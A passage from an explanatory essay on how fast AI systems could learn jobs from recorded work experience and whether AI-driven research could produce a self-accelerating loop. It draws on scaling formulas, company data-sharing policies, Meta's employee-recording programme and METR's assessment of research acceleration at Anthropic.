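$E$ is the error that no model can remove, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. If a company has divided its compute optimally between $N$ and $D$, an infinitely large model could reach the same error with less data by a factor of

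$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the original estimates of $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, this is about 8.5. Patel puts it at roughly ten and concludes that people must learn in a way this formula doesn't describe.

Games allow cleaner measurements because researchers can fix how much experience the learner gets. The Atari 100k test allows about two hours of play per game. "Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap" reports that EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns to predict a game and plans ahead, averaged 2.43 on a scale where 1 is human performance. Its median was 1.29, and it still did badly at some games with rare rewards. A later program, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, and did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. So sample efficiency has improved a great deal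 in some games without any deployment.

The essay argues that much of the remaining gap reflects what people already know. In one experiment it cites, researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise them. The time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. On this view, a pretrained model that learns a new notation from one example resembles a person who learns a new game quickly.

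Byrnes replies in the comments that programs like EfficientZero need less real experience only because they replay it or imagine much more, which makes them a poor comparison with people. The objection matters less for Davidson's purposes, because an AI that learned accountancy from a month of real invoices would be just as useful if it had also imagined another thousand years of them. But imagining them would take compute, and Davidson expects most further gains in sample efficiency to require more compute for each real example.

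### Testing a method on unfamiliar work

Davidson proposes a transfer test, which researchers could make stricter by tuning a new learner on code, mathematics and games and then fixing all its settings. Outsiders would then pick 50 unfamiliar jobs and give the new learner, an older one and some human novices the same small amount of experience in each. Both AI learners would need the same pretraining, because otherwise one might do better only because its training data included more about the jobs.

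Suppose the new learner needs 100 times less data than the old one for coding but only three times less for the outsiders' jobs. Most of the improvement would then be specific to the tasks researchers had tuned it on, which would support Reed's doubts. If the two figures were similar, Davidson's plan would look much more realistic.

Some experiments have tested parts of this. DreamerV3, an earlier version of the Minecraft program, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and matched or beat methods specialised for them. This is good evidence that one learning method can work on many problems without adjustment. But the tasks were games and other simulations, which a computer can run and score quickly, so the results are weak evidence about hospital scheduling.

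Another experiment described in the essay, by Lee and colleagues (2026), tested whether artificial practice can make a model better at learning language. They first trained a model on grids of cells that changed according to hidden rules. To predict a grid's next state, the model had to work out the rule from its earlier states. It then learned from web text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. Training first on the grids also worked better than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. The gain is small compared with what Davidson needs, but it shows that practice with no real-world content can help a model learn something quite different.

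Byrnes suggests a much harder test, in which an AI would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He says no existing general learning method could do this. "Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap" agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives about a 60% chance that a far larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some ordinary improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even two years of nonstop driving at 30 miles an hour would cover only about half a million miles, compared with the 10 billion that Tesla's customers have driven with its software.

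## How fast real-world experience can be gathered

Even an AI that needed no more practice than a person would need some experience of each job. In the Forethought essay, Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each occupation record their work on camera. If employers and workers cooperated, this would yield 300 years of experience of each job in four months.

### What four months of recording would capture

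The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people working for four months put in 4,000 months, or 333 years. The cost looks manageable too. Each person would record about 690 hours, so paying them $10 an hour on top of their normal wages would cost an AI company $6.9 million for one occupation, or about $6 billion for all 867 occupations in the US government's classification. Meta alone planned to spend roughly $140 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes*. The $10 is a guess, though, and employers would also want to be paid.

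Thousands of months of work recorded from different people also don't provide the same experience as a few long careers. Recordings of a thousand accountants from May to August, for example, would miss the December year-end.

Rare events are hard to record only if they happen to everyone at once. An accident that each electrician has once in 30 years would turn up about 11 times in 333 years of combined recordings. But if an industry has a crisis once a decade, the chance that one starts in any given four months is only about 3%, and recording ten times as many people wouldn't raise it.

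Cameras also miss most of the reasoning. Suppose a structural engineer glances at a drawing and sends it back. The recording doesn't show whether she noticed an overloaded beam or remembered a similar design that failed. She could narrate her work, but people often can't explain how they knew something was wrong. An apprentice can at least ask questions. According to Transformer, the employees in Reed's thought experiment about the chipmaker TSMC also advise the AI when it gets stuck, but he still expects the first attempt to fail.

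Davidson acknowledges that some skills are specific to one role, and that AI would have to learn them by shadowing the one person in that role. If a single administrator knows how a hospital's bed-booking system goes wrong, recording her for four months gives only four months of experience.

### Waiting that more copies can't shorten

Many copies of a model can share work, but they can't share waiting. A simple formula for the time needed to learn a job shows the difference:

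$$T \approx \frac{W}{n} + kd$$

Here $W$ is how long the work would take one copy, $n$ is the number of copies, $k$ is the number of times the AI has to see results before it can decide what to try next, and $d$ is how long those results take to arrive each time. Suppose a job takes ten years of work and three rounds of results, each with a six-month delay. One copy would need 11.5 years. A thousand copies would need only about four days for the work, but they would still wait 18 months for results, and so would a million copies.

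The delay varies enormously between jobs:

- **Minutes:** A programmer accepts or edits a suggested line of code almost immediately.
- **Months:** An AI system that chooses job applicants may have to wait six months to see how a new employee turns out, which allows two rounds a year.
- **Years:** Transformer suggests that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

Running extra copies of an AI system can sometimes reduce the number of rounds of testing needed. A retailer with 1,000 shops can test many prices in the same month instead of one after another. But it can't test its response to a competitor's price cut until the competitor makes one.

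When outcomes take years to appear, a model can learn from old records instead of waiting. A bank already knows which of its 2016 loans went bad, so a model can train on ten years of repayments in an afternoon. But the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its records are a poor guide for a model that would lend to different people than the bank did.

Matching people at a job should usually take an AI model less waiting than surpassing them. Experienced workers have already waited to see how many of their decisions turned out, and recordings of their work contain some of what they learned. A model could copy a good doctor's treatment decisions without following each patient for 20 years, but somebody would have to follow the patients to find better treatments.

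Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because safety limits how quickly each version can learn. AlphaZero didn't face this limit because a chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares the two.

The delay caused by Reed's failed first attempts would depend on what went wrong. Suppose recording takes four months, training takes two, and the first two attempts fail. If the recordings lacked something important, the company would have to start again each time and would finish in 18 months. If only the training method was at fault, it could reuse the recordings and finish in ten. McIntyre thinks such recordings are too unstructured for present methods, which suggests the training method would often be the problem, although the company might also discover that it should have asked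 the experts more questions.

### What AI companies may train on today

AI systems are already used for far more work than Davidson's volunteers could record. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 each used it for an hour a week, and 1% of that time went on skilled work, that would be 5 million hours of skilled work a week, or about 2,500 working years. The hour and the 1% are made up, but even if the total is ten times too high, ChatGPT would still be used for 250 working years of skilled work a week.

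Revenue is a rough measure of how much of the economy involves AI. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion, roughly 0.06% of world output. That understates its reach, because firms presumably pay much less for AI than the work it helps with is worth.

AI companies can't learn freely from all of this work. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says the company may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. By default, it doesn't train on data from its business products or its API, which other companies use to build on its models. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* also excludes its education and healthcare products. So OpenAI may train on a nurse's question if she asks it from her own account and hasn't opted out, but it needs the hospital's agreement if she uses the hospital's account.

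Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that consumers could still keep their chats out of training in July 2026. Anthropic does not train on commercial data by default, but its *About the Development Partner Program* describes how organisations can share their sessions with Anthropic when they use Claude Code, its coding agent. One administrator can enrol the whole organisation, although Anthropic informs the members. Anthropic keeps the data for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves the programme.

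Companies that make coding tools also treat individuals and businesses differently. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on sessions with the individual versions of its Copilot assistant unless users opted out. The change did not cover the Business and Enterprise versions. GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' sessions and reports "meaningful improvements", with programmers accepting more suggestions in several languages, but it gives no figures. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company may train on users' code, prompts and actions in the editor if they turn off a setting called Privacy Mode.

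JetBrains, which makes programming software, offered free subscriptions to a limited number of firms that shared detailed records, such as edit histories and commands (*Better AI Depends on Better Data*, 2025). Sharing is off for organisations until an administrator allows it, but on by default for people with free non-commercial licences. JetBrains delayed the launch after feedback from users to add more safeguards.

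Because of these defaults, the data probably overrepresents students, hobbyists and people working alone. An AI company may see the code for many small websites but very little of the code that runs a bank.

### Recording employees and hiring experts

Meta tried something close to Davidson's plan on its own staff. In April 2026 it told US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to teach AI agents to use computers. Jacobs reports in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* that the recording tool covered more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured messages that colleagues abroad sent to employees in the US.

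A large employer can collect experience quickly by recording its staff at work. If Meta recorded 10,000 people for two months, it would have almost 1,700 years of work, more than five times Davidson's figure for one occupation.

Keeping the programme going was harder. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it. Meta had not let them opt out at first, and they worried about passwords, immigration documents and being replaced. In late June, an engineer found that people across the company could see the recorded data, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. It was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta said participation would be optional if it came back.

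We don't know how much Meta learned from the data. According to NDTV, a manager said in July that Meta had not used the data to train its latest models. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, reportedly said it had been more useful than expected.

Meta owned the computers, employed the people and wanted the data for its own models, yet the recording lasted only about two months. An outside AI company would need permission from both the employer and the staff. Paid volunteers might object much less than Meta's employees did, but their work might also differ from that of people who refused.

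The law would slow recording in some countries. Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026) reports that German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a serious crime. Italy bans electronic monitoring of employees' productivity. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor, thinks recording like Meta's would probably also break the EU's data protection rules.

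AI companies can avoid most of these problems by paying experts to do the work outside their old firms. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for a project called Mercury. The Decoder's *Bloomberg*, a summary of the same report, adds that each participant built one model a week. At that rate, 100 participants could produce about 5,000 models in a year.

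Paying for expert work is a good way to get expert examples, but getting hundreds of years of experience this way would be expensive. At $150 an hour, Davidson's 690,000 hours would cost about $104 million for one occupation and $90 billion for all 867. An AI company would more likely buy a small sample of expert work in each field and spend the rest of its budget on simulated tasks.

### What might persuade firms to share

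Davidson mainly worries that firms will refuse to share their data for training, since an insurer's rivals could soon be using an AI trained on its claims records. He says the winning sales pitch to businesses today is a promise never to train on their data.

He thinks a high enough price could change their minds. Suppose an insurer expects its records to earn it $100 million in future profits, while an AI trained on them would be worth $1 billion across the industry. Any price between those figures would leave both sides better off. The AI company could pay in its own shares, which would give the insurer part of the gains from automation.

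An insurer's bargaining position depends on how unusual its data is. If ten insurers have similar records, the AI company may need data from only two or three, and the others would lose their advantage without being paid. That gives each insurer a reason to sell early. TSMC could hold out much longer because hardly anyone else has comparable experience. Davidson also accepts that some chief executives would refuse a good offer because they want to run their own business.

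He finds exclusive deals more convincing. An AI company would train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it, so the firm would keep its advantage. But the model would learn more slowly than one trained on data from many firms. A company with 60 employees would produce only 20 years of experience in four months, spread across all its jobs. That might be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person but would be far too little for today's models.

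Even exclusive deals could fail if firms didn't trust the AI company or employees resisted, as Meta's did. Davidson replies that in a competitive industry, firms won't keep refusing once a rival has automated its work and is taking their customers. He therefore guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the research-only loop.

A year seems possible but tight. In the example with two failed attempts, a company that could reuse its recordings would finish in ten months, leaving two for negotiations. A company that had to record again would take eighteen months. Hospitals and government offices could take much longer, because they rarely lose customers to a faster competitor.

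In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that AI companies may subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, especially on difficult and valuable work, and may withhold their best models from firms that refuse.

OpenAI already offers a small subsidy to some API customers who share their traffic. They get up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and up to ten million on smaller ones (*Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*). If a million tokens cost $10, the allowance for larger models would be worth about $3,650 a year, which might appeal to a start-up but not to a bank. OpenAI also tells participants not to include confidential or proprietary information, so the offer doesn't cover the kind of data that Davidson expects firms to guard.

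The threat would work only if the best model were much better than the alternatives. A bank that refused to share its data could switch to a rival AI company that promised not to train on it, or run an open model on its own computers. The best open models are several months behind, and many firms would probably accept that lag to keep their records private. They would find it much harder to refuse to share their data if continual learning gave the leading model an advantage that rivals couldn't copy.

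## How fast a research-only loop could run

If firms refuse to share their records, AI will learn the jobs done there more slowly, but a research-only loop wouldn't have to wait for those records. How fast the loop could run depends partly on how much AI research itself needs real-world experience. A simple model with made-up numbers helps show what Davidson and the sceptics disagree about.

### An illustrative model

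Let $A$ be the capability of the best AI system, and suppose it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall speed, and $p$ determines how the doubling time changes. If $p$ is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If $p$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

Suppose that existing capability contributes 0.2 to $p$, because old discoveries help a little with new ones. Research effort $R$ and real-world experience $X$ share another 1.2:

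$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{0.2}\,R^{1.2(1-s)}\,X^{1.2s}$$

Here $s$ is experience's share. AI does the research, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. If experience stays fixed, a 30% share gives a $p$ of 0.2 + 0.84 = 1.04, and growth accelerates. A 40% share gives 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92, and growth slows down. If experience also rises in proportion to $A$, because better AI gets more work, $p$ is 1.4 for both shares.

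The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take if the first one took a year.

| Experience | $p$ | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 40% share | 0.92 | 20 months | 13.0 years |
| Fixed, 30% share | 1.04 | 9 months | 8.9 years |
| Rises with capability | 1.4 | 1 month | 3.9 years |

With $p$ at 1.04, the loop technically counts as a software-only intelligence explosion, but each doubling is less than 3% shorter than the last, so most people would hardly notice the acceleration. Whether $p$ is slightly above or below 1 therefore matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. The loop is dramatic only if $p$ is well above 1 or $k$ is large to begin with.

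### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson thinks data problems would slow every step of the loop by about the same amount, and gives the example of each step taking 50% longer. In the model, this cuts $k$ by a third and leaves $p$ unchanged. With $p$ at 1.4, ten doublings would take 5.8 years instead of 3.9, and each doubling would still take 24% less time than the one before.

The sceptics think missing experience becomes a bigger problem as AI improves, which would lower $p$. If experience has a 40% share and stays fixed while capability doubles ten times, progress ends up about 28 times slower than if experience had kept pace. So Davidson and Reed could agree on how much the lack of data slows research today and still make very different forecasts.

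Davidson's assumption seems more reasonable for AI research, because a company's experience of AI research grows with every experiment. Reed's assumption fits other jobs better. A company will first teach its models the skills it can check, so the skills they still lack will increasingly be ones it can't.

Davidson accepts that $p$ would be lower if progress depends on methods that only work well in large training runs. He says in the Forethought essay that if holding training compute constant would have halved the pace of past algorithmic progress, this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". In the model, halving the contribution of research from 1.2 to 0.6 would reduce $p$ from 1.4 to 0.8. He classes this constraint as a shortage of compute, since it would arise however much data the company had.

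### If research can't replace experience

Under the formula above, a company can make up for missing experience by doing more research, although the amount of research needed keeps growing. Suppose instead that research is useless without a matching amount of experience, and that a company starts with enough experience to support eight times its present research but never gets any more.

The first three doublings take 12, 9 and 7 months, the same as if experience were unlimited. Then the experience runs out, $p$ falls to 0.2, and the next four doublings take 8, 14, 24 and 42 months. Growth accelerates until just before it stalls, so nobody could predict the stall from the early figures.

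Deployment experience is probably replaceable for some parts of research and not for others. A company can find out on its own whether a new network design trains faster, but to learn whether the resulting model is better at running a hospital ward, it eventually has to test the model in a hospital.

### Time spent waiting

AI research has to wait for results too. If it becomes ten times as fast but a fraction $f$ of the original cycle is waiting that can't be shortened, the overall gain is

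$$\frac{1}{f+\frac{1-f}{10}}$$

If research becomes ten times faster, the whole cycle speeds up 6.9-fold if waiting takes up 5% of it, 3.6-fold at 20% and 1.8-fold at 50%. Even if research took no time, the gains would be only 20-fold, 5-fold and 2-fold. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

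Anthropic could let Claude review more of the code if it accepted the risk. Training runs that take months are harder to avoid. Eth and Davidson list their length as one of the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, though they expect better algorithms to shorten training as well.

Waiting also takes up more of each cycle as everything else gets faster. If it starts at 20% of the cycle, it rises to 71% after research speeds up tenfold. This gives a company a strong reason to work on problems that produce quick results, even if slower ones matter more to its customers.

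### The economists' model

Nine economists, two of them at METR, make the same argument more carefully in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They use *recursive self-improvement* loosely to mean feedback from AI's abilities to AI research, and ask when that feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate even if a company gets no more staff or chips.

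Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Here $A$ stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which efficiency improves, and $C$ is the capability of the models. Progress accelerates if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

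The first term measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. The product measures the loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then find better algorithms. The left side plays the same role as $p$.

Cunningham and colleagues' model treats data as an input to capability. If data runs short, better algorithms may no longer make AI systems much more capable, which would weaken the loop. They don't settle how likely this is. They cite Millidge's view that most progress comes from data, but also the earlier finding by Ho and his co-authors that AI systems had come to need less of it. They add that companies are only beginning to learn how to build good RL environments and that AI could help design them.

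A larger version of the model includes deployment. Better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and produces more data, and both improve AI further. This resembles Patel's broad intelligence explosion, except that the copies don't have to learn on the job. The economists leave this loop out of their calculation because they expect it to be slower. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) does include economic feedback. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years.

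### Fifteen per cent per point

To find out whether today's feedback is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate from past models how many points a given gain in efficiency adds. They conclude that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

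Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI wasn't clearly speeding up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and 16 increases of 9% make a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very likely exaggerating, so 9% may be too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but has been getting stronger.

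The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to rise. If it rises tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rises only 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, which would raise the threshold to about 42%. In a note published by METR, two of the economists call their calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

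Eth and Davidson's 2025 analysis gave more support to an explosion, but it concerned a future in which AI does all the research. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and found that this probably outpaces the growth in the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also count compute for experiments as research effort. Because that compute has been growing very quickly, counting it makes each discovery appear to take more effort, and so makes acceleration look less likely.

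Researchers don't yet know whether AI labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Measuring whether research can replace real-world experience would be even harder, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much of that experience they use.

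Some evidence also suggests that automated research runs out of easy gains. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than people's progress did. This was one task with one kind of agent, and a better model might find further improvements where this one stopped.

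### How much AI has sped up AI research

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

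Even if these ratings are right, they don't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it shares with people, or smaller, if the tasks it leads weren't delaying other work.

OpenAI also published an update on automating research in September, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can work under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The writer Ramez Naam, however, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

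How fast new models improve is a better test of the loop than who did the work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra summarises the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this pace. Anthropic crosses it when its models' overall capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

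METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside measurement so far. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR puts the range at 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

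80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR considered other causes of the change. Growth in compute didn't account for it. New staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted so long. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

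Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other companies speed up too. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already met it.

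### What a twofold speed-up implies

In the illustrative model, barely accelerating growth could not come close to doubling its rate within a year. Capability would have to rise about 33 million-fold before the growth rate doubled if $p$ were 1.04, but less than sixfold if $p$ were 1.4. If METR is right about the cause, either the feedback is strong or AI gave research a large one-off boost, perhaps because coding agents became good enough to rely on.

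A one-off boost would raise $k$, and progress would continue at the new, faster pace. Strong feedback would keep raising the pace. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's scores suddenly started rising about twice as fast around October 2025, which looks more like a one-off boost. But a year of scores from a few models is too little to rule out gradual acceleration, and METR found signs that AI could soon contribute more on its own.

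Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This somewhat supports the case for a fast loop, but if research depends on an input that can't be replaced, progress may show no sign of slowing until that input runs out.

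Anthropic's acceleration also didn't happen in a research-only loop. The company was adding chips and serving customers the whole time, and it could train on some of their sessions. METR's result is fairly strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without users.

### Research skill and other skills

METR warns that the index it used measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. This matters because AI research includes many such tasks. For example, a company can time a training run or count a model's mistakes on a test.

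Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it do other work. The condition for accelerating research includes only the narrow ones. Each model could therefore be better than the last at improving its successor but hardly better at selling insurance or managing a building site. They consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, and expect it to extend to software, games and mathematics.

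AI research isn't entirely narrow, since it also takes research taste, and models seem to be improving at that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

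A narrow loop could also stall for reasons unrelated to data. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and progress would stop there until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a "growth spurt".

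The loop would spread to other skills if it found a better way of learning, as Davidson expects. Cunningham and colleagues also think this is possible, since a system trying only to raise its test scores might discover an algorithm that learns efficiently on the job. The benefit of such a discovery would depend on how much progress in research reduces the experience a model needs for other jobs.

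Suppose a model needs 3,000 years of recorded work to learn a job, and the loop improves algorithms a thousandfold. If the amount of recorded work needed shrinks by the square root of that improvement, the model will need about 95 years of it, which 1,000 people could provide in five weeks. If it shrinks only by the tenth root, the model will still need about 1,500 years, which would take the same people 18 months.
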